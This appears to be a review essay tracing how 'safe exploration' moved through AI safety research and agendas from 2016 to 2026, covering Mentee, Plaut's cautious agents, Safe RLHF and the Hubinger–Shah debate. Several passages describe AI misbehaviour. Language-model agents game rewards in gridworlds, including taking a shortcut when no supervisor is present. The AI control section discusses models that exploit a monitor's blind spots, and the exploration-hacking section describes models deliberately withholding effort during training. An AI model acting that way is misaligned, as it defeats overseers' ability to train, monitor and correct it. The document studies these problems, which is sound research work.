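Here $h_{<t}$ is everything the agent has done and seen before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the future reward it can expect under its own policy, and $V^*_\nu$ is the most that any policy could expect from the same position. The guarantee is weak because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. An agent trapped in a pit satisfies it, because no policy could do better from there.

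Even this weak guarantee, asymptotic optimality, requires an agent to keep trying dangerous things until one destroys it. Suppose the agent tries something a hundred times without benefit and then stops for good. Some computable environment would have looked exactly the same so far but would give maximum reward forever after the hundred-and-first attempt. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. The agent therefore has to keep trying everything for as long as it survives. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most $(1-\epsilon)^k$. With $\epsilon$ at 1 per cent, that is below 1 per cent after 500 attempts.

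Cohen and colleagues assume in their proof that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. Under that assumption, the agent ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. They conclude that the problem is fundamental and won't diminish as AI improves.

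Their own agent, Mentee, explores by handing control to a mentor, who may be a person. The mentor need not be an expert, but the designers must trust the mentor not to cause the disasters they fear. Mentee starts with a probability for every possible environment and for each policy that the mentor might be following, and updates both by Bayes' rule. The information gained from a stretch of experience is the amount by which it changes these beliefs:

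$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_{\nu,\pi} w'(\nu,\pi)\, \log \frac{w'(\nu,\pi)}{w(\nu,\pi)}$$

where $w$ is the probability given to environment $\nu$ and mentor policy $\pi$ before the experience, and $w'$ is the probability afterwards. Mentee can estimate how much it would expect to learn if the mentor took over for $m$ steps. It defers to the mentor with probability

$$\beta = \sum_{m} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \min\Bigl\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Bigr\}$$

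where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the expected gain from $m$ steps of mentoring as Mentee would have estimated it $k$ steps ago, and $\eta$ sets its general eagerness to learn. (Early on, $k$ can't reach back before the first step.) The weights add up to at most 1, which makes the total a valid probability. For example, the term for a single step of mentoring has a weight of one half. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the expected gain is 2 bits, that term adds 0.1 to the probability of deferring. When Mentee doesn't defer, it takes the action that its current beliefs rate best.

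Cohen and colleagues prove that, if Mentee's concern for the future fades at a bounded rate, its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would expect to gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible because it begins with a finite amount of uncertainty. They also prove, under the same condition, that Mentee earns at least as much as the mentor in the long run. It eventually predicts accurately what would happen if it followed the mentor, so if it were earning less it would change its behaviour.

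An approximation of Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid containing traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorems don't make Mentee safe overall. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but acting on mistaken beliefs while exploiting can still lead to disaster. The full agent also reasons over every computable environment, which no real computer can do.

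Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) addressed that gap in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They multiply together the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand rounds. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either constantly ask a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, the agent can ask less and less often and still end up nearly as safe as the mentor.

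In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone in states close to ones it has already asked about, and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. Learning theorists usually accept a total shortfall that grows more slowly than time does. Here the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, has to shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer, because even a constant amount could mean one irreparable mistake.

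### Constraints on what language models write

In 2023, a team at Peking University applied constrained RL to language models with a method called Safe RLHF. Ordinary RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people prefer. In Safe RLHF, people compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One network learns a reward from the helpfulness judgements, another learns a cost from the harmlessness judgements, and a Lagrangian method balances the two.

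Safe RLHF therefore answers part of the objection that somebody must write the cost function by hand. It doesn't need to solve safe exploration, because the model only produces text and can't do much damage while it learns. If it writes a recipe for poison during training, two scoring networks give the recipe a low reward or a high cost, and nobody uses it. Human raters may read some unpleasant text, but the harmful answers hurt no one outside the training run, however many there are. The danger begins when users receive the answers, after exploration has ended.

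Researchers have kept the same separation as models have gained the ability to act. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models for tasks such as freeing space on a full disk, where a careless agent might delete important files. Instead of using a real disk, a second language model simulated the tools and their results. The four models learned without exploring, from pairs of better and worse attempts drawn from 3,888 already recorded from 27 models.

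Before safety training, all 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested tended to act at the first opportunity, before finding out what they needed to know. Safety training changed that, and 84 per cent of the gain survived further training for helpfulness. Safety and helpfulness traded off against each other throughout, although some recorded attempts were both safe and helpful.

Research on robots that follow spoken or written instructions has taken a similar course. *Physical AI* describes SafeVLA, which applies constrained RL to models that turn images and instructions into movements and reduced safety costs without reducing task success. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a model with a Lagrangian method inside a video predictor that generates what the robot's camera would see, so unsafe movements during training cause no physical damage. Training had to be made more tolerant of the predictor's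 errors, which carry over because each predicted frame feeds into the next.

### The gridworlds with language-model agents

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017) includes a grid world called Island Navigation, in which an agent must reach a goal without walking into the surrounding water. In 2026, Çağatan and Zhao, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned all nine worlds into text and gave them to language models. The prompt showed the grid and the four possible moves, but didn't state the goal, the rewards or the dangers.

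Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without training them on the worlds. On Island Navigation the models scored between 43.7 and 46.0, against a maximum that Çağatan and Zhao roughly estimate at 45. A model that has read about islands can know that water is dangerous without entering it. This supports the suggestion in the 2016 list that a little knowledge can replace dangerous trials. The agents in Safety Gym had no such knowledge.

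The models did much worse where the reward differed from what the designers wanted. These worlds give the agent a visible reward and keep a hidden score for safety. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, and the agent loses reward for crossing it only if a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini earned 28.1 in visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. One model got a good hidden score by accident in a world that tests whether agents accept being switched off, because it mistook the switch-off tile for an object to collect.

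Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model make several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that do better than the rest. In Absent Supervisor, the models found the short cut at once. It beat the more varied attempts in its group, so GRPO reinforced it, and the models stopped trying alternatives before they had found the safe path. In Boat Race, they stepped back and forth over one rewarding tile instead of completing laps. The largest model earned a visible reward of about 22 there, but its hidden score was near zero out of a possible 50 or so.

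The smaller models failed differently in Island Navigation. They treated the water as the goal, perhaps because both end the episode. A model loses a point for each step, so one that walks into the water after two steps loses about 2 points, while one that wanders for the full 50 steps loses 50. Training therefore taught the smaller models to enter the water quickly. One run of the largest model learned to reach the real goal, but its other runs did not do so reliably.

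Çağatan and Zhao attribute this outcome to the models' initial competence. A beginner that moves at random will eventually find the safe path, but a model that can already read the grid goes straight to the nearest reward. They tried assigning credit to individual steps, prompting the model to look at unexplored areas, giving it a longer memory of its moves, and rewarding randomness in its output. None changed the outcome, though the exploration prompt delayed it, and a stronger reward for randomness made the models write nonsense.

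Some of Çağatan and Zhao's conclusions go further than their results. The untrained small models started near the bottom of the scale, and training raised their hidden scores as well as their visible rewards. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model's hidden score went from −62.5 to about 25, while its visible reward rose to about 40. Training opened a gap between the two scores, but it did not make the model less safe than before. The worlds are also tiny, and Çağatan and Zhao leave agents that use tools or write code to later work.

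Still, this is the opposite of the problem Amodei and colleagues worried about in 2016, that an agent would try too many things, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. These models tried too few, and settled on an unsafe habit that a little more exploration might have corrected. A cost constraint would not help unless the cost function included the forbidden tile, and even then the models would have to find the other path.

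### How far the problem is solved

Safe exploration is close to solved for robots whose dangers engineers can list in advance, if the engineers also have a good simulator or a cautious controller to fall back on. The filtered car and the real race car both learned under those conditions. The tasks were small, and the race car's guarantee covers only average cost, but the remaining work is mostly ordinary engineering. For a robot that has no safe fallback, or that may break something it can't repair, the theory offers little beyond asking for help from someone with more knowledge.

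Language models that only write text did not need a solution to safe exploration, but agents that operate a shell, a browser or someone else's server do. The methods that work for cars, stopping and simulation, suit these agents poorly, because stopping doesn't undo an email already sent and no simulator reliably predicts how the rest of the internet will respond. An agent's general knowledge will keep it away from many obvious hazards, as on the island, but the gridworld results suggest that the same competence can make it settle too early on whatever the reward happens to favour.

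The timing is also evidence against the idea that success caused the decline. The best results on learning without violations come from late 2025 and early 2026, years after alignment researchers had turned to other problems, and Wendl and colleagues still described safe exploration as a major challenge in practice.

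## What research agendas said from 2016 to 2026

Research agendas set out the problems that a group or a single researcher thinks are most worth working on. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed safe exploration as one of five problems. The alignment researchers who set priorities were listing other problems long before a race car could learn within its safety limits.

Four later agendas are useful for comparison. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve problems under four headings. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) also lists twelve, chosen because they bear on existential risk, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) collects problems that the company's Alignment Science team hopes outside researchers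 will take up. The newest, Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, sets out one researcher's own programme and is undated, but it cites work from 2026.

| Year | Agenda | Where the phrase "safe exploration" occurs | Standing | Where its content now falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Concrete Problems in AI Safety | In a heading | One of five problems | Its own heading |
| 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Only in the title of a cited paper | Not a listed problem | Constraints and caution, under "unintended consequences" |
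| 2022 | Hendrycks and Mazeika | Once, in a worked example in an appendix | Not a listed problem | Fallback policies, under anomaly detection; moral behaviour in games |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Neither in the headings nor in the paragraphs that introduce them | Not a listed direction | Monitors and restricted environments, under AI control |
| 2026 | Plaut | Once, in a figure caption | No heading of its own, but central to two of five projects | Learning with and without a mentor |

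The phrase "safe exploration" has disappeared from research agendas faster than the subject has. Plaut uses it only in describing a diagram, yet two of his five projects concern how an agent can learn when one bad trial may be ruinous. A search for the phrase alone would group his agenda with Anthropic's, which is mostly about other things.

Agendas are also selective. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive. Anthropic's team made its list by asking members to describe problems they thought important, and compares the result to a tasting menu. Researchers may leave a problem off such a list because they think it is solved, unimportant, or being handled well elsewhere, and they seldom say which. Four documents are also a small sample for ten years. Hendrycks is the first author of two, and none is an official agenda of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a broad survey of the field,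 or an international report. They are better evidence of what particular researchers did with the problem than of how the whole field ranked it.

### Two of the 2016 authors revise the list

Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both the 2016 list and the 2021 agenda. Schulman worked at OpenAI, which had released Safety Gym two years before the agenda, and he was the lead author of the paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm used to normalise Safety Gym's results. The agenda also cites the Safety Gym paper, so ignorance of safe exploration can't explain why it is missing from the agenda's list of twelve.

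Hendrycks and colleagues describe their work as "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems", written with five years of hindsight. Most of the original five are easy to find in it:

- Reward hacking became "proxy gaming". The example is a boat in a racing game that scored well by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.
- Distributional shift became part of robustness to "black swans", rare and extreme events outside a system's past experience.
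- Negative side effects moved to "unintended consequences".
- Scalable oversight has no heading but turns up in several places, for example in a proposal for systems that verify claims people can't check in a reasonable time.

Hendrycks and colleagues cover safe exploration only in part of one sentence, under unintended consequences. The sentence recommends teaching systems to abide by constraints, "be less brazen, and act cautiously". For constraints, it cites the Safety Gym paper and *Trial without Error*, a 2018 paper by William Saunders and others on making RL safe through human intervention. Both papers are about harm that an agent does while it learns. A few lines earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agents that prefer reversible actions to irreversible ones, an idea that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had discussed in 2016 as a way to limit where an agent may explore.

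The advice on constraints doesn't distinguish harm during training from harm afterward. An agent that drove into hazards a thousand times before learning to avoid them would satisfy it, because the trained agent would obey its constraints. PPO-Lagrangian did something like this in Safety Gym. The violations during training were the problem in 2016, but under the 2021 heading they are at most a drawback of the way a well-behaved agent was produced.

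Training does come up elsewhere in the 2021 agenda, as the stage at which a model acquires something bad. An attacker may slip poisoned examples into the training data, giving the model a hidden "backdoor" that makes it misbehave when it sees a particular trigger. A large model may also develop a dangerous skill that nobody planned, and Hendrycks and colleagues ask for training techniques that prevent this. They also want systems that keep adapting after release, when training and use overlap and exploration could hurt the public. The danger they raise there is poisoned data, and they cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting abuse in 2016. They don't mention harm from the system's own experiments.

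The kind of system that had come to dominate the field probably helped cause this change of focus. The new problems in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) come largely from massive pretrained models such as GPT-3, a language model that picked up arithmetic as it grew, although nobody had set out to teach it any. During pretraining, a language model predicts existing text and takes no actions, so it can't have an exploration accident. This only partly supports the explanation that the conditions that would make safe exploration urgent had not yet arrived, because the paper also says that neural networks were rapidly gaining the ability to write code and interact with the outside environment. It uses this to argue for research on cyber defence, and so treats the ability that would later make training runs dangerous as a security problem.

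Hendrycks and colleagues don't directly say why they dropped safe exploration, but two remarks come close. Comparing their agenda with the 2016 list, they write that they "focus here on problems that remain unsolved". This probably explains the general shape of their list rather than any single omission. Read strictly, it would mean that they thought safe exploration was solved, but the evidence of the time doesn't support that, since the first results close to violation-free learning were years away. At the end of the appendix, they add that some problems proposed in earlier years "have been discarded", but they don't name any.

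In the same appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rate each problem from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, which is how much progress a researcher can expect. Unintended consequences gets two dots for importance, three for neglectedness and one for tractability. Three dots for neglectedness mean that leading conferences consistently publish few papers on the problem. One dot for tractability means that a large research effort would probably not be productive yet, either because researchers lack the concepts or because the work needs far more advanced systems.

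That verdict is plausible for power-seeking or for side effects in general, which share the heading, but it fits constrained RL badly. Researchers in that area had a benchmark with 18 test environments and several families of algorithms to compare, so they could at least measure their progress. The grade covers the whole heading, so it doesn't show how constrained RL alone would have been rated. It does suggest a drawback of the move, because a researcher choosing a topic from the 2021 table would have found what remained of safe exploration under a heading that offered little hope of quick progress.

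### The list of 2022

Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of twelve problems drops "unintended consequences," the 2021 heading that had included safe exploration. The list keeps one part of that heading as power aversion, which means discouraging models from seeking more power than a task needs. It has no replacement for the other parts, which covered reversible actions, constraints and avoiding disruption, and the references no longer include the Safety Gym paper.

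One mechanism from the older work, switching to a safer policy, survives under a different name. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that anomaly detection, which flags inputs or events unlike anything seen before, could let a model "execute a conservative fallback policy". The trusted policies of 2016 and the cautious controller in the race-car experiment had the same function. But an anomaly detector reacts to an unfamiliar situation, whereas a safe-exploration method reacts to the risk in the agent's next action, which can be disastrous even in a familiar situation.

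Hendrycks and Mazeika use the phrase "safe exploration" only once, in an appendix. They propose that researchers fill in a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", about how their work affects existential risk, and they complete it for five published papers as a demonstration. One of these papers presents Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games whose source code is annotated so that killing counts against an agent and kindness counts in its favour. According to the sheet, the games will allow researchers to improve "alignment and safe exploration in a quantifiable way". The 2021 agenda cites the same games under a direction called translating values into action. At least part of safe exploration had therefore come to mean whether agents behave morally, which covers any harmful act, whether or not the agent is still learning.

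The questionnaire also contains the closest thing to an argument for leaving safe exploration to others. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. If a method makes models safer only by making them more competent, it has what they call a capabilities externality, and the method's overall effect is unclear because competence can also do harm. They count "sequential decision making abilities in typical environments", which RL trains, among general capabilities. They say that a better world model makes an agent more capable and may also make unintended consequences less likely, and that optimisers with longer horizons might act more prudently and avoid irreversible actions.

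Neither example mentions safe exploration, but the one about world models applies to it directly. The most successful later methods, including the one that trained the race car, use world models, so a researcher applying the 2022 test would have to count much of that work as capabilities research. Methods that need less compute do poorly on another question in the sheet, which asks whether an approach trades off strongly against capability or economic value. The Lagrangian methods had this problem in Safety Gym.

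I doubt that the test explains the omission by itself.

Adversarial training, which hardens a model by training it on deliberately misleading inputs, also reduces ordinary accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika mark this tradeoff on the question sheet in their worked example, but they still put adversarial robustness first among their twelve problems. They also warn that no single answer on the sheet determines whether a piece of work matters.

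Their standard for success may have counted for more. They measure reliability in "nines". An event that goes well with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 90 per cent is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. Safety Gym's limit allowed 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If each step counts as one event, an agent that exactly met the limit was safe 97.5 per cent of the time, which is about 1.6 nines. For ordinary risks, Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that some level of reliability is good enough. For existential risks they do not, because such a failure "cannot be tolerated even once". A researcher with that standard would see little in a benchmark where agents bump into things 25 times an episode and carry on.

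On the other hand, they defend small, measurable stand-ins for future problems, or "microcosms", against the demand for maximum realism. They also write that a problem is more likely to be tractable if researchers are making progress on benchmarks for it, as they were for safe exploration. But safe exploration may have looked less neglected than its rivals. They treat a poor fit with companies' short-term interests as a sign of neglect, and a company loses money when its robots crash during training. They never scored safe exploration, so this is a guess about how they would have rated it.

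The 2016 list was announced as a Google Brain agenda, but in 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika used Google Brain as their example of a company group with no safety research team.

### From ignorant agents to untrustworthy ones

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 list, later co-founded Anthropic. The company's 2025 recommendations come from its Alignment Science team, not from Amodei and Olah, and the team says they don't describe Anthropic's own projects. The recommendations cover how to measure capabilities and alignment, understand what a model is "thinking", control and oversee models, and make them robust to attack, and end with two smaller topics.

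The methods that most resemble safe exploration belong to the field of AI control, which means deploying a model with enough safeguards that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The model works in a restricted environment, and a second AI system, the monitor, screens inputs and outputs. This is similar to blocking a learning robot's dangerous movements and to the trusted-policy approach of 2016.

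In 2016, Amodei and colleagues worried about an agent that does harm because it doesn't yet know better. Anthropic's team worries about a model that may know exactly what it is doing, which makes the monitor's job harder. If a monitor misses one dangerous action in a hundred and an agent attempts 200 of them out of ignorance, about two get through, provided the agent's mistakes are unrelated to what the monitor misses. An agent that can work out what the monitor misses may get all 200 through. Anthropic calls this a core challenge for monitoring, because the monitor's failures may be concentrated in the episodes where the model is behaving maliciously.

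A monitor built to catch deliberate harm should also catch accidental harm, so work on control could protect a training run as well as a released product. But Anthropic frames control as a question about deployment, and a model in training keeps changing, unlike a deployed model with fixed behaviour. If a harmful act gets past the monitor during RL and earns reward, the update makes the model more likely to repeat it, so the model drifts towards whatever its overseers miss.

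Under scalable oversight, Anthropic's recommendations discuss a problem closely related to safe exploration. Developers may want to reward $R^*$, such as answers that are correct, but be able to measure only $R$, such as answers that human judges believe are correct. A model that can predict the gap between the two, $R - R^*$, may learn to exploit it. The recommendations therefore address training in some detail, but they focus on whether the model will learn the wrong behavior. None of the headings covers the separate problem of an agent that causes harm while learning the right behavior, for example by deleting somebody's files.

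Constraints on actions come back in the last topic, on groups of interacting AI agents. The team suggests restricting the actions agents may take in particular contexts, and learning those restrictions from observation. This is fairly close to the learned cost functions that Ray and colleagues left to future work in 2019, but the purpose is now to prevent coordination failures between agents that may each be well behaved.

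The 2025 list is therefore mixed evidence that researchers reclassified the problem. Its sections on control and oversight include many of the methods of safe exploration. No one says the methods came from safe exploration research, and quite possibly they didn't, since computer security has long used sandboxes and restricted permissions.

### Plaut's agenda of caution

Benjamin Plaut of UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI begins his agenda with an argument that seems to exclude safe exploration. Designers presumably would not release a system that did bad things in training, he reasons, so if it does bad things in use, the cause is probably some difference between the two settings. Plaut calls this a simplified argument and lists exceptions. Still, it treats training as the period in which designers find out whether a system is safe, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016)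 treated it as a period in which people could get hurt. The argument would not cover the OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, which was still in training.

Plaut returns to the older problem by asking what an agent should do once it notices that it is somewhere unfamiliar. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and one day finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot can't tell which from its old data, because all three are consistent with everything it has seen. More varied training would help with vases, but the designers can't foresee everything. He concludes that the robot should recognise that it is uncertain, ask for help, and do something harmless until help comes.

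He therefore rejects learning by trial and error wherever a mistake can be permanent. In his example, a problem called Heaven or Hell, an agent must choose between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other gives 0 forever. The agent can't tell which is which before it chooses, and its first choice is permanent, so any rule it follows does badly in some version of the world. He adds that many results in safe RL avoid this difficulty by assuming that no single error is too harmful, for example by bounding the safety violation at each step. Safety Gym also has such a bound, because it assigns every unsafe step a cost of exactly 1.

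Some extra assumption is therefore unavoidable. Plaut's papers on avoiding catastrophe by asking for help prove guarantees for an agent that can ask a mentor. A newer result, which he obtained with Sarah Liaw, doesn't need a mentor. The agent starts with a policy it learned in training. In each new situation it can commit, and follow that policy, or abstain, and fall back on something safe that earns nothing. Committing in an unfamiliar situation may earn a reward or lose a great deal, and an agent that abstains never finds out which.

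The assumption that makes learning possible is that the reward for committing can't fall off suddenly. Describe each situation by a point $x$ whose distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is, and let $f(x)$ be the average reward for committing there. If the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$f(x) \ge f(0) - L\,\lVert x \rVert$$

Since the policy works in familiar conditions, $f(0)$ is positive. Take $f(0) = 1$ and $L = 2$. Up to a distance of 0.5, committing can't lose on average. At a distance of 3, it might lose as much as 5 per attempt. The algorithm divides the space into small regions and marks those near the origin as safe to explore. In each safe region, it commits until it has enough evidence that committing there loses. Beyond the boundary it always abstains, even though committing would have been beneficial on average in some of those regions.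 The agent's total shortfall, compared with the best possible policy, grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

"Safe" here means that the agent can bear the losses it takes while learning. More actions count as safe when the agent has more decisions ahead of it, presumably because it has more time to make up for the losses from an experiment. This is the reverse of the setting with permanent mistakes, in which a longer run calls for a smaller total risk. The smoothness assumption, that similar situations have similar outcomes, also rules out abrupt changes in outcome. Plaut raises this limitation in a proposal for future work on close calls. A car that misses another by inches has done no damage and has learned something valuable, but a model with this assumption has trouble representing the difference between a near miss and a crash.

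Both theories depend on the agent knowing how unfamiliar its situation is, and the experiments suggest that this is the weak point. Plaut and his collaborators used CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The trained agent collects it about 95 per cent of the time. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent jumps past it and runs to the right-hand wall, because that had always worked. The team then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of an episode, and compared ways of deciding when it should do so.

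Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks for help whenever the probability of its most likely action falls below a chosen threshold. Under the other, it asks at random with a fixed chance at each step, so the longer it goes without finishing, the more likely it is to have asked. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask. Plaut describes every method as moderately successful at best. He points out that asking after a long delay works only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm, unlike mistakes in the settings that matter for safety.

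Results with language models are more encouraging, though the test was easier. With Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and others, he ran 12 models on 144 tasks in which another language model emulates the tools, and added instructions on when to quit a risky task. An automatic evaluator scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Telling the models only that they were allowed to quit raised safety by 0.17. The team had not yet compared the instructions with a prompt that asks for safety without mentioning quitting, so the gain may come from the reminder to be careful.

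Plaut's agenda comes closer than the other three to continuing the 2016 work on safe exploration, which had already listed asking for help and falling back on a safe policy as approaches. It also shows the subject moving from RL theory towards language-model agents that use tools. Plaut considers the objection that his programme is just scalable oversight, rather than the objection that it is safe exploration under another name. He answers that in scalable oversight the overseer usually has to find the problem, whereas he wants the agent to find it and speak up, and that his work also covers agents with nobody to ask. The agenda is the programme of one academic and his collaborators, not a company's or a government's list of priorities.

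### Another meaning of exploration

Alignment researchers now also use "exploration" when discussing a nearly opposite worry, exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain things during training so that the training can't change it. RL can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. If a model recognises that its developers want to strengthen a skill, or find out whether it has that skill, and it never seriously tries, it gets no reward for success and the skill stays hidden or undeveloped. A search of recent agendas for "exploration" may therefore turn up work unrelated to the damage an agent might cause while it learns.

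Exploration hacking also differs from what happened in the text gridworlds, where the models stopped looking for alternatives too but gave no sign of withholding anything.

Both worries apply to methods that rely on an agent's own caution. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his approach as part of training an aligned agent, not as a way to detect a misaligned one. Abstaining is similarly hard to interpret. An agent that declines a risky task during training may be showing the restraint that safe-exploration researchers hoped for, or it may be hiding what it can do, and its actions look the same in both cases.

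## The reasons researchers gave

The research agendas gave few reasons, but some alignment researchers did argue about safe exploration itself in online posts and comments. The most direct of these arguments began about a month after OpenAI released Safety Gym. In December 2019, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, published a post called "Safe Exploration and Corrigibility". Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, objected in the comments that Hubinger had mixed up two problems. Hubinger tried again in January 2020 with "Exploring Safe Exploration". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, described the new post as a clarification of the old one in its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). Alex Ray, the first author of the Safety Gym paper, joined the discussion under the new post.

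### Two kinds of exploration

Hubinger first distinguished random exploration from learned exploration. He argued that epsilon-greedy exploration, which is random, is in a sense easy to make safe. If the cleaning robot's ordinary policy is safe, its random actions will also be safe on average, provided that its surroundings can tolerate them. Ensuring that they can is an ordinary engineering problem, which might involve covering the sockets, for example. Many newer algorithms instead reward the policy itself for behaving unpredictably or reaching unfamiliar situations. The same policy then both explores and cleans, so an engineer can no longer check one without the other.

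Shah replied that epsilon-greedy isn't safe in the sense machine-learning researchers usually mean, because a random action can still land the agent in a trap. He also distinguished two kinds of exploration. In across-episode exploration, the training algorithm, which people design, gathers data that will help in later episodes. In within-episode exploration, the trained policy itself seeks information that helps it in the current episode. His example of the second kind was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Because its trainers had randomised features of the game, it would find out how much health Roshan, a powerful monster, had in the current match.

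Hubinger accepted the distinction and built his second post on it. A car whose reward covers only the current trip has a good reason to slow down at a blind corner and look, since a crash would lose it the reward from the rest of the trip. It has no reason to try swerving so that it will drive better next week. The training algorithm has to make it swerve, and the swerve may well lose reward on that trip. Hubinger thought safe-exploration researchers were really working on reducing the reward lost to across-episode exploration. He considered the work most important for systems that learn while operating in the real world, where bad exploration could mean crashing a real car to get more data about crashes.

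### Whose accident?

According to Shah, machine-learning researchers call exploration safe if the agent doesn't make a mistake, even by accident. Hubinger asked whose point of view determines whether a mistake is an accident.

An engineer outside the system would call any failure that nobody intended an accident. This includes a cleaning robot pushing a wet mop into a socket, and also a robot covering up messes because its reward counts only visible mess. Hubinger pointed out that this definition covers most of what AI safety researchers worry about, so it can't single out one problem.

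Another possibility is to define an accident as anything that earns a very low reward under the training objective. The socket would still count, but so would an office carpet that the robot ruins with the harsh chemicals it learned to use in a factory. Every failure to carry good behaviour over to new conditions would count, and safe exploration would become another name for generalisation.

Hubinger thought it made most sense to define accidents by the model's own goals, as failures that the model did not intend and would not endorse afterwards. This definition assumes that the model is coherent enough to have intentions. A robot that wants clean floors and burns out its circuits in a socket has had an accident, because it would have avoided the socket if it had known more, but a robot that starts a fire on purpose has not. Preventing accidents in this sense means making the model better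 at getting what it wants, so Hubinger concluded that this was "just a capabilities problem" and not really a safety problem.

He wrote that the argument did not invalidate current safe-exploration research, because he thought the usual definition misdescribed that work. He proposed defining safe exploration as "improving across-episode exploration", which would have widened the field to include, for example, the study of which exploration methods help a model pursue its present goal and which help its trainers correct that goal.

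He illustrated the difference with a model that was trained to reach the end of a maze but learned to look for a green arrow instead. In a larger maze, it will explore well enough to find the arrow. It won't try both the arrow and the end to see which one its trainers meant, because finding out that its goal is wrong wouldn't help it reach the arrow. Better exploration of this kind makes the model more competent at the wrong task. Plaut's CoinRun agent, which jumped past the coin to reach the wall, later failed in a similar way.

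Hubinger's claim that safe exploration is a capabilities problem concerns what kind of work will eventually produce a careful model. It does not address how much harm a model does while it is still being trained, which Safety Gym's cost rate was meant to measure. Hubinger's own definition does take this harm into account, since across-episode exploration happens during training, but a reader who remembered only the claim about capabilities would miss that.

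The argument also assumes that the training objective includes the harm, since greater competence doesn't reduce harm otherwise. In Safety Gym, ordinary TRPO earned more reward than ordinary PPO but also exceeded the cost limit by more. Neither algorithm's reward included the cost, so training gave even the more successful agent no reason to avoid driving through hazards.

### Constraints and outer alignment

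Shah protested that he had only reported the usual definition, never endorsed it, and he objected to alignment researchers giving an established machine-learning term a second meaning. Hubinger corrected his own post. Shah agreed that the definition makes little sense for powerful AI systems, because it relies on the judgement of an engineer outside the system, but he thought it made a lot of sense for the systems of the time. For example, an engineer who wants to train a self-driving car without a single collision can guide the training with knowledge that the car lacks. Shah cited four papers that took this approach, including "Trial without Error", and said that none of their algorithms, nor any in Safety Gym, improved exploration from the agent's point of view instead of the engineer's.

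He then asked Hubinger for a case that would count as improving across-episode exploration but not as preventing accidental mistakes. Hubinger said he wasn't sure how to give one, since he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear meaning. But his own maze example comes close. A training algorithm that made the model try both the arrow and the end would improve across-episode exploration, yet the model that goes straight to the arrow makes no mistake by its own standards. To that extent, Hubinger was addressing a different problem as well as changing the definition, and Shah had already suggested that the two problems should have different names.

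The two men's views were closer on constrained RL. Hubinger regarded a constraint as part of the objective, "only specified slightly differently". If a designer rewards a robot for reaching goals and limits it to 25 unsafe steps, the reward and the limit are both part of what the designer wants. He therefore called constrained optimisation more a matter of outer alignment (choosing a training objective that captures what people want) than of safe exploration. He allowed that it also has a safe-exploration component, to the extent that it restrains the exploration added during training.

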